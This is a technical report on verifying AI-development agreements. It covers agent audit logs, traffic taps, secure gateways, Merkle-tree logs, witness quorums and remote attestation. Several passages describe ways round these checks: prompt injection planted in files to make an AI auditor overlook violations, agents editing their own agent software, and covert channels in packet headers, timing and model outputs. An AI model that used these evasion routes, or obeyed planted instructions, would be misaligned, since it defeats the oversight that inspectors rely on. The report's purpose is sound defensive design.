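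For the kernel, the verifier could ask whether any training job had loaded the new code, whether the task came from the customer-serving team, and whether the agent that assigned the task had also ordered tests of new model designs. The auditor could answer all three questions without releasing any code, if the prover had included the relevant records in the files.

Rowstron tested the method on the published code of 21 computer science papers, using five broad questions about each. An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. Two of the questions asked whether the code matched the paper. When the verifier's agent was given a randomly chosen wrong paper, it correctly answered "no" to both every time. The other three questions were about the code alone, such as whether it was complete or of production quality. 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed when the agent was given the wrong paper,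 even though the code was the same. Rowstron found that these were mostly borderline cases, but many judgements about purpose would be borderline too.

The prototype has other limits. It only emulated the protected hardware, and it sent the material it read to an outside company's model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because the smaller models that would fit inside the protected area perform worse. Rowstron did not check every answer by hand. The system also does not stop a prover from planting instructions in its files for the auditor to overlook violations. It preserves signed evidence of the planted text, but this is useful only if somebody later has a reason to look for it.

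Automated inspectors can also miss visible defects. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), a study of computer network operations, gave two AI verifiers six sound files of evidence and 24 altered ones. Each altered file had one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both verifiers accepted all 24. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound files, but the researchers had written it to catch exactly those kinds of defect. The verifiers ran on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, so a stronger model might have done better.

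### Rules about acts

A more basic objection to all these methods is that purpose depends on intent. No instrument records what a manager had in mind when assigning a task, and a careful cheater will never write it down.

An agreement can avoid part of this problem by regulating acts that a log can record. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggest limiting how long agents may work autonomously and preventing AI systems from starting training runs. To check either rule, a verifier needs accurate records of start times, jobs and who assigned each task, but doesn't need to know anyone's motives. For the kernel, a rule might forbid any training job from loading agent-written code unless the prover had registered the change beforehand. Compliance would then not depend on why agent 2071 wrote the kernel.

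A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* favors clear limits of this kind. The reader doubts that covert cheating would be cheap to deter if detection relied on inspector agents instead of a hard limit on computing power or a list of approved models. Across a large site, even a small error rate in judging purpose would produce many false alarms.

But rules about acts can also be too broad or too easy to evade. The registration rule would burden companies that fine-tune models for ordinary customers. A ban on agents starting training runs would still let agents do all the research, as long as a person approved each run with one click. Choussat and Khoja therefore want human inspectors inside the companies, with access to messages, worklogs and code. The inspectors would identify the jobs that use the most computing power and judge whether they were research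 into new capabilities. This would again require judging purpose, and would give foreign inspectors far more access than Cankaya's design would. Like compute accounting, it could miss many small experiments.

Another option is to define forbidden work by its effect. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if those improvements would increase capability or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. If the attention kernel counts as such a method, it falls under the restriction even if the team only wanted to serve customers more cheaply. The log already contains the main evidence, the 18 percent gain in speed. An international body would interpret the boundary and sort restricted work into a controlled category, which it would monitor, and a banned category.

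Effects can be hard to predict, however, a difficulty Scher raises about a related measure in which organisations register their research plans before starting work. He expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse. If the log showed forbidden research, either the reviewers had misjudged the plan or the prover had bypassed the process, and bypassing it would be a flagrant violation. The verifier could compare the log with the registered plan, which the prover wrote before it knew which entries an auditor would open.

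Some work will remain ambiguous under any of these rules. *Article IX* of the same draft treaty provides for auditors in high-risk organisations and gives projects "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research" as an example of where to put them.

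## Where in the data center to record activity

The prover normally writes and runs the software that records an agent's prompts, tool calls and code changes. A verifier that distrusts this software can ask for evidence from the machines and cables it uses. This evidence is harder to falsify, but also harder to interpret.

An agent's request passes through several layers. The agent software gives the model its instructions and carries out the commands the model writes. A model-serving interface delivers each prompt to the model and returns the answer. If the agent runs an experiment, a job scheduler assigns accelerators to it. On every server, a host operating system starts programs and opens files, sometimes under a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Below these are the accelerators' firmware, the network links and the memory.

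The table's software entries are based on how such systems ordinarily work. For the network, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* compares the possible positions.

| Recording point | What it captures | Who controls the recorder | What the verifier has to trust | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Prompts, reasoning text, tool calls, task-givers | Prover | The agent program, and that no agent has altered it | Agents that run outside it |
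| Model-serving interface | Model version, input and output tokens | Prover | That it names the real model and logs every request | Requests that bypass it, and the later use of an answer |
| Job scheduler | Program, user, start time, number of accelerators | Prover | That job descriptions match the programs | Work on machines outside its control |
| Host operating system or hypervisor | Programs started, files opened, network connections | Prover, though attestation can show which software is running | The server's processor and its maker | The purpose of a program, and most activity inside the accelerator |
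| Accelerator firmware | Operations, memory use, snapshots of weights | Chip maker | The chip's design, manufacture and keys | Who asked for the work, and why |
| Front-end links | Bytes entering or leaving a group of machines | Verifier, while the prover checks the output | The cabling and the guarded perimeter | Work that stays inside the group |
| Storage links | Data and weights loaded, weights saved | Verifier, while the prover checks the output | The cabling and the guarded perimeter | Calculations between one load and the next |
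| Back-end links | Intermediate results passing between accelerators | Verifier, usually by random sampling | The cabling, and that the sampling is random | Work inside one server or copper-wired rack |
| Memory | Contents at the moment of a challenge | Verifier's probe | The timing of the machine's answers | Contents at other times |

The agent software can record that agent 2071's goal was a faster attention kernel, but a cable between two accelerators carries only long lists of numbers. To interpret those numbers, the verifier has to know which job, part of the model and training step they belong to, and that information comes from the prover.

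The agent software is also the easiest layer to falsify. The prover can edit it, and so can the agents, as some did in the Hugging Face attack.

Accelerator firmware runs close to the computation and can sign its records, but the verifier has to trust the chip. Cankaya advises against trying to build processors that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the trace elements in its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

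His own design combines two layers. The verifier's equipment fingerprints the bytes on a cable, and the prover has to give an account of its work that explains those bytes.

### Fingerprinting the traffic of one pod

The basic unit of this design is a pod, a group of accelerators with fast connections among themselves and a monitored front-end link to everything else. Guards, sensors and inspections have to ensure that there is no other way in or out. Network data travels in packets, each with a header, which contains addresses and sequence numbers, and a payload, which contains the data itself. A tap on the front-end link captures a request as follows:

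1. The request enters the pod, and the model's answer leaves over the same link. The tap receives both, mixed with file transfers, administrators' logins and other agents' requests.
2. The tap hashes the payloads of a group of packets together. Its fixed circuits read the headers but do not interpret the payloads, so it cannot tell a prompt from a photograph. This simplicity leaves an attacker few ways to take control of it.
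3. The hashes leave on an optical fiber. Equipment belonging to the prover retransmits them in batches or at random times, which removes any message hidden in the light or the timing. Both parties receive the same hashes and record when they arrived. The tap sends no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry a secret message.
4. The prover calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the verifier's tap has sent nothing else.
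5. The prover keeps the plaintext, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest.

Splitters let the prover and verifier check each other. A splitter is made of glass fibers fused together so that some of the light goes down a second path. The prover uses one to copy whatever the tap sends, and the verifier's device uses another to confirm that the prover's equipment passed the hashes on unchanged. Both sides can inspect the glass, which contains no logic that could be sabotaged.

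The manifest links the hashes to particular pieces of work. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and a 120-packet answer is followed by a 70-packet answer. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. Unless the prover keeps track of which packets each hash covers, it cannot reproduce the data behind either hash when the verifier asks.

Cankaya proposes a private manifest and an optional public one. The prover keeps the private manifest until an audit, and it can contain the tokens themselves and fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. The public manifest gives the verifier only broad labels, such as which hashes belong to an answer and which to a file download. Without these labels, the verifier would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a complete file. A false label may misdirect a challenge, but it does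 not change the hashes, which the verifier already holds.

If the traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the tap, the hashes cover the encrypted data, and the prover has to store the keys for a later audit. Trusted execution environments can hide those keys even from the machine's owner, so a site that uses these environments to protect customers could be unable to decrypt its own records.

If a research agent's software runs on a server outside the pod, every prompt and answer crosses the tapped link. But servers inside the pod also have ordinary processors, and an agent running on one could call the model, edit code and test it locally, and send out only the finished program. To recover the steps in between, an auditor would have to rerun the whole task. An agreement that relies on pod taps should therefore require agent software to run outside the pods.

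### Front-end and back-end traffic

Front-end traffic, such as prompts, answers and administrators' commands, runs between a group of machines and the outside world. Back-end traffic stays inside the data center. Some of it passes between accelerators and storage, and recording this traffic can show what data a job read and when it saved a model's weights. The rest passes between accelerators working on the same calculation.

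Inference fits inside a small perimeter because a few hundred accelerators can hold a large model and answer requests without using other pods. The heavy traffic between those accelerators doesn't have to cross the tap. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Nvidia H100-class chips produces 385,000 tokens a second. A common streaming format sends each token in a message of about 250 bytes, so the unit's output is about 0.77 gigabits a second, which an inexpensive 10-gigabit network card could handle.

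Large training runs use tens or hundreds of pods. Each pod calculates gradients, the proposed adjustments to the model's weights, and has to share them with the others. The links connecting one pod to the others can carry 204.8 terabits a second, more than 250,000 times the front-end figure. The verifier can either draw one perimeter around the whole training cluster or tap these faster links.

Recording everything on the fast links is impractical. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every fiber and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder. Capturing 0.01 percent of the traffic would still produce about 20 gigabits of data a second. But a single sample could be valuable, because a set of gradients is effectively unique to the calculation that produced it. The prover would not know in advance which set the recorder would capture.

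Some links are difficult to tap. A splitter takes light away from the working connection, and links that use the cheaper fiber for short distances often have little light to spare. Copper cables cannot be split passively, so a tap would have to read the electrical signal and send it on. Cankaya expects that developing such a tap would require help from equipment makers and take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Nvidia already connects 72 accelerators by copper in a single rack. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, almost as many as the whole example site, so a frontier training run could finish inside one pod without sending any traffic through a tap between pods.

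Small experiments are a bigger gap in enforcing research restrictions. A training experiment on eight H100s fits in one server, so its gradients would never cross a link between servers. The verifier would have to rely on the code that entered the pod and the results that left it.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap. It puts a "Secure Gateway Device" on the links between a data center and the outside world. Besides hashing, the device must stop the prover from smuggling out results in ways that the hashes would not reveal, and it must stop the verifier from receiving anything except hashes.

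A computer can smuggle data in packet headers. When it opens a connection, it chooses a port number, and choosing between 5000 and 5001 can send one bit to an accomplice. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers. If one party chose those numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each party's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message.

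The tap adds no secret random number to the data it hashes, so the verifier could guess the contents of very short messages. A single token in a standard wrapper has only about 200,000 possible values. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

This design has only been simulated. The simulation, written in Python, processed about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. The paper cites devices built by other researchers that clean packet headers at the higher speed, and similar hardware already used by stock exchanges and military networks. The German stock exchange, for example, has used 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic. Such systems show that fast capture works, but their users did not have to protect them against the owner of the building.

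The storage estimates assume a site with 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If every token travels in its own 200-byte message, the prover has to keep 1,260 petabytes a year. If every message gets its own hash, the verifier has to keep another 200 petabytes a year. These are deliberate overestimates, and grouping tokens and packets could cut them by several orders of magnitude. In the same format, the example site's agents would generate about 26 terabytes a day.

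The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Accelerators may round numbers differently when they repeat a calculation, so a replay check may have to tolerate small differences in the output. A prover could encode a message in those differences, at an estimated 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 accelerators at full capacity, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay could remove most of this leak. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, would carry only about one kilobit a day.

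If every token at the example site crossed the gateway, the same rate would give 150 kilobits a second. At that speed, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 20 months, while sending out ten pages of text describing a better training method would take about two seconds. The gateway would therefore be much better at containing a secretly trained model than at containing a research finding.

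The paper lists other limits. The gateway does not restrict hidden messages entering the site, and it fails if there is any other route out, such as radio or signals on the power line. It is also meant to stop results from leaving and does not directly prevent hidden computation. This matters especially for research agents, because a finding made on one set of machines might be used on another set in the same building without crossing the gateway. The paper focuses on answers to outside customers, but its design allows the gateway to sit deeper in the network. For research agents, the boundary of each pod is a better place for it.

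### Amodo's work on taps

Besides its pilot on H200 chips, Amodo Design has projects on packet hashing, tap design, power analysis and memory wiping. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes this work but gives no test results. According to Cankaya, the firm has also compared how tapping technologies affect signal strength, reliability and delay. It is still studying whether splitters work at the speeds of modern AI networks under realistic conditions. The findings will help determine whether back-end taps can be installed soon at a reasonable cost or early systems should rely on front-end taps alone.

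Much of the engineering has not started. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a packet-hashing tap, reports that the approach needs 17 workstreams, of which Amodo rated only four as active.

Amodo has also built a prototype of a simpler device, which limits the bandwidth of each server tray instead of recording its traffic. Training across many machines needs far more communication than inference, so a low enough limit should prevent such training while still allowing inference. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators in which bandwidth limits separated the two. A limit between groups of chips would not stop experiments small enough to fit inside one group.

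### One request from agent 2071

Suppose the example site divides its accelerators into 40 pods of 250 and runs its agent software on ordinary servers outside the pods. Each pod serves 750 agents, and the answers it sends them use about 75 megabits a second on its front-end link. At 14:20, agent 2071 asks the model how to speed up the attention kernel.

The agent software records the prompt, the task identifier and who assigned the task. The serving interface adds the model version and sends the request to pod 17, where a front-end tap hashes its packets along with those of other agents. Inside the pod, accelerators exchange intermediate results over back-end links, which have no taps, so nobody records these results. The answer, which contains new code and a command to test it, leaves through the same front-end tap.

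The agent software then submits the test, and the scheduler records the program and assigns it one accelerator in pod 31. That pod's tap hashes the code as it arrives. The server's operating system logs the program's start and the files it opens, and a tap on the storage link would hash any test data the program loads. Firmware could report how heavily the accelerator was used. A memory challenge, in which a machine must answer timed queries about the contents of its memory, would catch the program only if it came during the few seconds of the test. Finally, the measured speed leaves pod 31 in packets that the pod's tap also hashes.

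If the prover later deletes the task from its software logs, the verifier still has the hashes from both pods. The prover would have to produce data that matches them, so it cannot substitute a harmless conversation. The taps would not show whether the task-giver field was false, and they would have no trace of the field if it never crossed a tapped link.

### Which combination suits which rule

A front-end tap on every pod, with a manifest based on the serving logs, is the best starting point for checking that only approved models run. An auditor can then replay a sample of requests on the declared model. Taps on the storage links would add evidence of any other weights being loaded.

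Verifying a ban on large training runs requires less detailed records. At a site meant only for inference, the parties can keep the pods separate or limit the bandwidth between them, and use front-end taps to check what goes in and out. A site that may do some training needs either a perimeter around the whole cluster or sampled taps on the back-end links, together with the prover's records of each run.

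Rules about who may start a job or which code it may load depend on the scheduler and the agent software, because taps cannot show whether a person or an agent made a decision. Taps can only establish what code and commands crossed them, and when.

Enforcing a ban on research into more capable successors requires the most extensive recording. The agent software has to run outside the pods and keep complete records, and every pod needs front-end taps, including pods that run small experiments. The agent records contain the evidence of what the work was for, and the taps make those records hard to rewrite later. Back-end taps would add little until the research reached a larger scale.

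## How to build the log and who should hold it

The agent software, the scheduler and the taps all produce entries, and most of them end up on the prover's own disks. The log has to be structured so that the verifier can detect any later change to an entry.

### A hash chain of four entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Part of agent 2071's work might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

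| Entry | Content | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 2071 receives the kernel task | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent 2071 rewrites 220 lines of code | 7c1e | b309 |
| 3 | A training job loads the new kernel | b309 | 52fa |
| 4 | The job saves its results | 52fa | e86d |

If the prover later changes "training job" in entry 3 to "speed test", the hash of entry 3 becomes 90b7, but entry 4 still contains the old hash, 52fa. The prover can write 90b7 into entry 4, but this changes entry 4's own hash from e86d to 1d44. In a longer chain, every later entry would need the same repair.

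An owner who holds the signing key can make all these repairs and sign the new entries. A server calculates millions of hashes a second, so repairing even a billion entries would take hours at most. The new chain would pass every internal check, and the verifier could detect the change only if it already held e86d.

The prover therefore has to send out regular checkpoints, which are signed fingerprints of the whole log at one moment. Until a checkpoint leaves the building, the prover can rewrite or delete everything logged since the last one. With one checkpoint a minute, the log entries at risk would cover about 90 million tokens at the example site.

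A chain is also awkward to audit. To check entry 3 against the latest checkpoint, an auditor has to work through every later entry, which is slow and exposes unrelated records.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing the entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962) described the original system in 2013 for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, revised the design.

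The tree below is for a log of eight entries. The label h3 stands for the hash of entry 3, and h34 for the hash of h3 and h4 together.

```
                    root
                 /        \
             h1-4          h5-8
            /    \        /    \
         h12     h34    h56     h78
         / \     / \    / \     / \
        h1 h2   h3 h4  h5 h6   h7 h8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, it works as follows:

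1. The prover supplies entry 3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5-8.
2. The verifier hashes the entry to get h3, and combines it with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1-4.
4. It combines h1-4 with h5-8 and compares the result with the root in its checkpoint.

If the prover had changed entry 3, the result would not match. The verifier never sees the other seven entries, but it does receive h4, so each entry needs its own secret random number, as with any commitment.

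Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A trillion entries is slightly less than 2⁴⁰, so a proof needs 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes at 32 bytes each. At a billion entries a month, roughly the pace of Anthropic's action monitor, a log would take about 80 years to reach a trillion.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Say the verifier holds a checkpoint from when the log had six entries. The root at that time was the hash of h1-4 and h56. The prover now sends h1-4, h56 and h78. The verifier combines the first two to reproduce the old root. It then combines h56 with h78 to get h5-8, and combines h1-4 with h5-8 to get the new root. If the prover had altered entry 3 in the meantime, no value of h1-4 would fit both roots. For a trillion entries, this proof needs at most 41 hashes.

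In Certificate Transparency, the log also gives each submitter a signed receipt. If the log later cannot prove that it included the entry, the receipt is evidence of misconduct. For this to work at a monitored data center, someone other than the prover has to hold the receipts.

A public log also lets outsiders spot false entries. For example, the owner of a website can read the certificate logs and notice a certificate that nobody should have issued. An outsider who sees only hashes of agent activity cannot do this.

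### Split views

A consistency proof protects a reader who has kept an earlier checkpoint, but the prover can keep two logs and show each one to a different reader. Suppose the prover shows China a log in which entry 3 records a speed test. It shows a second log, in which entry 3 records the training job, to an international body whose auditors may replay the job. Entries are only ever appended to each log, so every proof succeeds.

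Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can get around their checks in this way. Their design therefore has to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to other work. The problem matters when several states rely on the same log, but it does not arise when a single verifier keeps every checkpoint, because there is nobody else to deceive.

Readers can compare their checkpoints, a practice called gossip. If China and the international body hold different roots for a log of 1,000 entries, the prover's signatures on both are proof of deception that anyone can check. If their checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two, which the prover cannot supply if the logs conflict. But gossip detects a split view only after it has happened, and the readers need a communication channel that the prover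 does not control.

Witnesses check each checkpoint before anyone relies on it. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed, requests a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the new one, and countersigns only if the proof succeeds. Readers reject any checkpoint with too few countersignatures. Because a witness handles only hashes, a neutral state can do the job without seeing the prover's records, but it cannot tell whether an entry is true.

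Witnesses are of little use if they all side with the prover or all side with the verifier. The prover's allies could countersign both logs, so their signatures would add nothing to the prover's own. The verifier's allies could refuse to sign honest checkpoints and then accuse the prover of failing to publish any.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the witnesses are the United States, China, Brazil, India and Switzerland, and a checkpoint needs three signatures. One dishonest witness is enough to defeat this rule. The United States, as the prover, could send one log to China and India and a different one to Brazil and Switzerland. Each pair would sign in good faith and the United States would sign both, so both logs would have three signatures.

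If a rule requires signatures from q of n witnesses, any two valid checkpoints share at least 2q − n signers. A split view can succeed only if all the shared signers are dishonest. The table assumes the prover is one of the five witnesses.

| Signatures required | Accomplices the prover needs for a split view | Refusals by other states that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
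| 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 |

Requiring four of the five signatures is the best compromise here. It has the same effect as ignoring the prover's signature and requiring three of the other four.

The agreement could also require China, the main rival, to sign every checkpoint. The prover would then need China's help to show anyone a second log, but China could stop the log on its own by refusing to sign. To limit this power, the rules could require any witness that refuses to sign to publish the two checkpoints and the failed proof, so that the other witnesses can repeat the check.

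### Signing keys and clocks

Someone who steals an ordinary signing key can sign false entries with old dates. Forward-secure signing prevents this by replacing the key at short intervals. For example, the recorder could create a new key every hour, sign its public half with the old key, and erase the old private key. A thief who broke in at 15:10 could forge entries from 15:00 onwards, but not earlier ones, because the private keys for those would already be erased.

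Once a checkpoint reaches the verifier, it protects the older entries it covers. Forward-secure keys are therefore most useful for entries still waiting to leave the site, for example during a long network failure. These keys give no protection if the prover copied the first key at installation, so the verifier needs evidence that the recorder created the keys itself and never released them.

The time in an entry is only the prover's claim. A timestamp authority can sign an entry's hash together with the current time, which shows that the entry existed by then. But the prover might have written it days earlier. To rule this out, the verifier can issue an unpredictable number every minute, which the recorder has to include in its next entry. The recorder must then have written the entry after the verifier released the number and before the authority signed the hash.

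Rival states may not agree on a timestamp authority. They could instead rely on the arrival times that both sides record in Cankaya's design. Because the prover's equipment may delay the hashes, the parties would have to agree on how much the two clocks may differ.

### When the log stops

A power cut, a full disk and sabotage can all leave the same gap in a log. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado) reports that existing tamper-evident logs often raise false alarms after ordinary crashes, because entries or integrity data still in memory are lost. Treating every gap as a crash would also be unwise, since investigators saw evidence of log tampering in 72 percent of the attacks they examined, according to a finding the paper cites.

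HardLog reduces the problem by moving entries quickly to a separate audit device. The device accepts new entries but does not let the monitored computer change or delete old ones. It treats two kinds of event differently:

- Before a critical event, such as starting a program or changing permissions, the computer sends the device all waiting entries, including the one for the new event. The event goes ahead only after the device has confirmed receipt.
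- Less critical events, such as reading a file, proceed at once, and their entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. An attacker needs a few hundred milliseconds to erase its traces.

The device needs about a second of backup power to save what is in its memory. When its storage is almost full, it stops accepting entries and signals the computer to pause any program that would generate more. Ahmad and colleagues built a prototype from an ordinary development board connected by USB, and it slowed typical programs by 6.3 percent on average.

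HardLog was designed for a company that wants to investigate a break-in, so it assumes an honest owner and no physical attacks. It disregards any entry written after an attacker has taken over the operating system. A dishonest prover controls the operating system from the first day, so all of its entries would be disregarded. The company's administrator can also delete old logs remotely. A version for treaties would have to require both sides to approve deletions and take its entries from recorders that the prover does not control. Critical events could include starting a training job, loading new weights or changing the agent software.

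When the log stops, allowing a budget of unlogged accelerator-hours is more practical than pausing all work. Pausing would be the safest response, but it would be expensive and would let the verifier halt a rival's data center by disabling its own recorder. At the example site, an experiment of 10²¹ operations takes about 700 accelerator-hours. The whole site could finish that in a little over four minutes, while a single server with eight accelerators would need three and a half days. A fixed grace period of ten minutes would therefore be too long for a site-wide failure and needlessly strict for one server.

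An interruption could trigger these steps:

1. The recorder stores entries locally, and the scheduler starts no new jobs on the affected machines.
2. If the budget runs out, running jobs pause as well.
3. When the connection returns, the recorder sends the stored entries and adds one giving the start and end of the gap.
4. The verifier compares the gap with independent measurements and chooses some of the surrounding jobs for audit.
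5. Repeated gaps lead to the agreed steps of increasing disclosure.

The prover might also drop hashes before they reach the verifier and blame the connection. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign the roots of a Merkle structure designed for growing logs, so that the next root to arrive would reveal that earlier hashes were missing. He has not settled on this design or decided whether the verifier should keep a machine in or near the prover's building.

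### Who keeps the readable records

Checkpoints are enough for the verifier's day-to-day work, but an audit requires the plaintext. Leaving the plaintext with the prover, as Cankaya does, protects the prover's secrets but lets the prover destroy the evidence. The hashes that both sides keep cannot restore a lost record. Accidental loss is also likely, since a single 20-terabyte drive could hold most of a day's traffic from the example site's agents.

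Cankaya treats missing plaintext as a failure of the challenge, just like plaintext that does not match its hash. The penalty has to be at least as severe as the one for a proven violation, or a guilty prover would be better off destroying the records. An honest prover would then need to keep copies in more than one building. Regenerating the data when an auditor asks for it would save storage, but losing one old set of model weights could make months of records impossible to reproduce.

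Storing the records on site under joint control would make it harder for the prover to destroy them unnoticed. The prover's systems would write encrypted records to drives in a room that both sides had locked and sealed, and each side would hold half of the decryption key. But the prover would still own the building and could seize the drives or cut off the power. It could also leave the drives intact and refuse to open them, much as Iran withheld the recordings made by nuclear inspectors' cameras. The verifier would at least know that something had happened. If either side lost its half of the key, the records would be unreadable, so the parties might instead divide the key into three parts, any two of which would open the drives, and give the third to a neutral state.

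Copies held by an international body would survive the destruction of the data center. But that body would become a target for intelligence agencies interested in AI, and Cankaya's design does not let confidential data leave the site, even encrypted. If the copies were encrypted and only the prover held the key, it could claim to have lost the key, which would be no better than losing the plaintext. If the body held the key, one disloyal employee could expose everything. Under one of Cankaya's sample rules, an independent body receives only commitments to saved versions of models and their training data, not the contents.

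An agreement could combine these arrangements. The prover would keep the bulky token records, a jointly sealed store would hold the much smaller records of tasks, code changes and job launches, and an international body would keep the checkpoints. If the token records were lost, there would still be evidence of what each agent had been asked to do.

The parties also have to decide how long to keep the plaintext. A US rule that Cankaya cites, which the government withdrew in May 2026, required federal civilian agencies to keep full copies of network traffic for 72 hours at the highest of its four logging levels. An auditor who arrived after six months would need the plaintext kept for far longer. Cankaya also plans to search old records again, which is a reason to keep them until the agreement ends. If both sides approve deleting an entry's plaintext earlier, its hash can stay in the tree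 so that proofs for other entries still work.

### Standards and drafts

The IETF's closest finished work concerns supply chains. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a general way to log statements that each have a single signer. The IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* specifies signed proofs that a log includes an entry and that entries have only ever been added to it. Both documents are on the standards track, while both versions of Certificate Transparency have experimental status. The IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), which defines how programs would communicate with such a log, was still a draft in May.

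A treaty could use these formats for its checkpoints and manifests, but they do not specify what an AI agent should record. Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose ways to specify this. Both are proposals by individuals, not standards, and Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained record with fields for the agent, session, action and outcome. When software blocks an agent's decision, the August revision requires that software to record the refusal before the action could run, because a later entry would not prove that the block had worked. The record must also identify any separate program that wrote it, so a reader can tell whether the agent logged its own activity. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional, although a verifier would need both.

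*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a draft that was due to expire in September, proposes a single file that contains an agent's log and a program to check it. Each entry's hash covers its number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and the previous hash, but not the agent's inputs or outputs. The prover could therefore change agent 2071's prompt from "speed up training" to "speed up customer service" without breaking the chain, even though Stone claims that a change to any field is detectable. Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain. A verifier should use its own checking program, not the one in the prover's file.

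Both drafts start a new chain for each session, so the prover could delete an entire session without breaking any other chain. Putting every session into one Merkle tree with regular checkpoints would prevent this.

Neither draft fully settles which agent a signature belongs to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared access keys, which do not distinguish one agent from another. Giving each agent its own key would help, but anyone who copied the agent could copy the key too. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee an agent is the only copy unless its identity is tied to hardware.

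## Tying log entries to hardware through remote attestation

Remote attestation ties the log's signing key to one machine and the software on it. A chip in the machine signs a report of the software the machine has started, and a verifier compares it with a list of approved software.

*RFC 9334*, written for the IETF by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture, which describes the procedure in terms of roles. It calls the party that checks a report the "Verifier", but "appraiser" avoids confusion with the state that verifies a treaty.

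| Role | Task | Who might fill it under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | A server in the prover's data center |
| Endorser | Vouches for the chip's key and its ability to measure software | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the measurements to expect from approved software | Usually the manufacturer, but here both states together |
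| Verifier (the appraiser) | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The rival state or a neutral body |
| Relying Party | Decides what to do about the result | The rival government |

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose agent 2071's software runs on server 88 at the example site, where a small recorder program writes and signs the log entries. The appraiser wants to know whether this is the recorder that both states approved.

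1. In the factory, a security chip on the server's main board receives a private key that should never leave it. The chip maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. This certificate is the endorsement.
2. When the server starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the operating system, which hashes the recorder. This process is called measured boot, and each hash goes into a register in the security chip.
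3. The appraiser sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce.
5. The appraiser checks the signature against the endorsement, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the register with the reference value.
6. It reports a match, a mismatch or a stale answer, and the rival government decides how to respond.

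Software cannot write to the register directly. It can only extend it, and the chip then calculates

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program).

The result depends on every program and on their order. A malicious recorder could not remove its own hash after starting, because only a restart resets the register.

Without the nonce, the prover could save one good report and keep presenting it. But the nonce only shows that the signature is recent, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the measurements may be much older. If server 88 started in March and someone altered the recorder in its memory in April, a report signed in May would still contain the March hashes.

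Frequent challenges make it risky to restart a server with unapproved software. As calculated earlier, an experiment of 10²¹ operations would occupy one eight-accelerator server at the example site for three and a half days. If each server receives an average of one challenge a day, at random times, the chance that none arrives during the experiment is about 3 percent. Using more servers for less time does not change this chance, because the total number of server-days stays the same. The server must have only seconds to answer, because otherwise the prover could restart it with the approved software before responding.

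Attackers can also use the reports to find machines that run firmware with known weaknesses. A prover may therefore prefer to send its reports to a neutral appraiser that passes only the result to the prover's rival.

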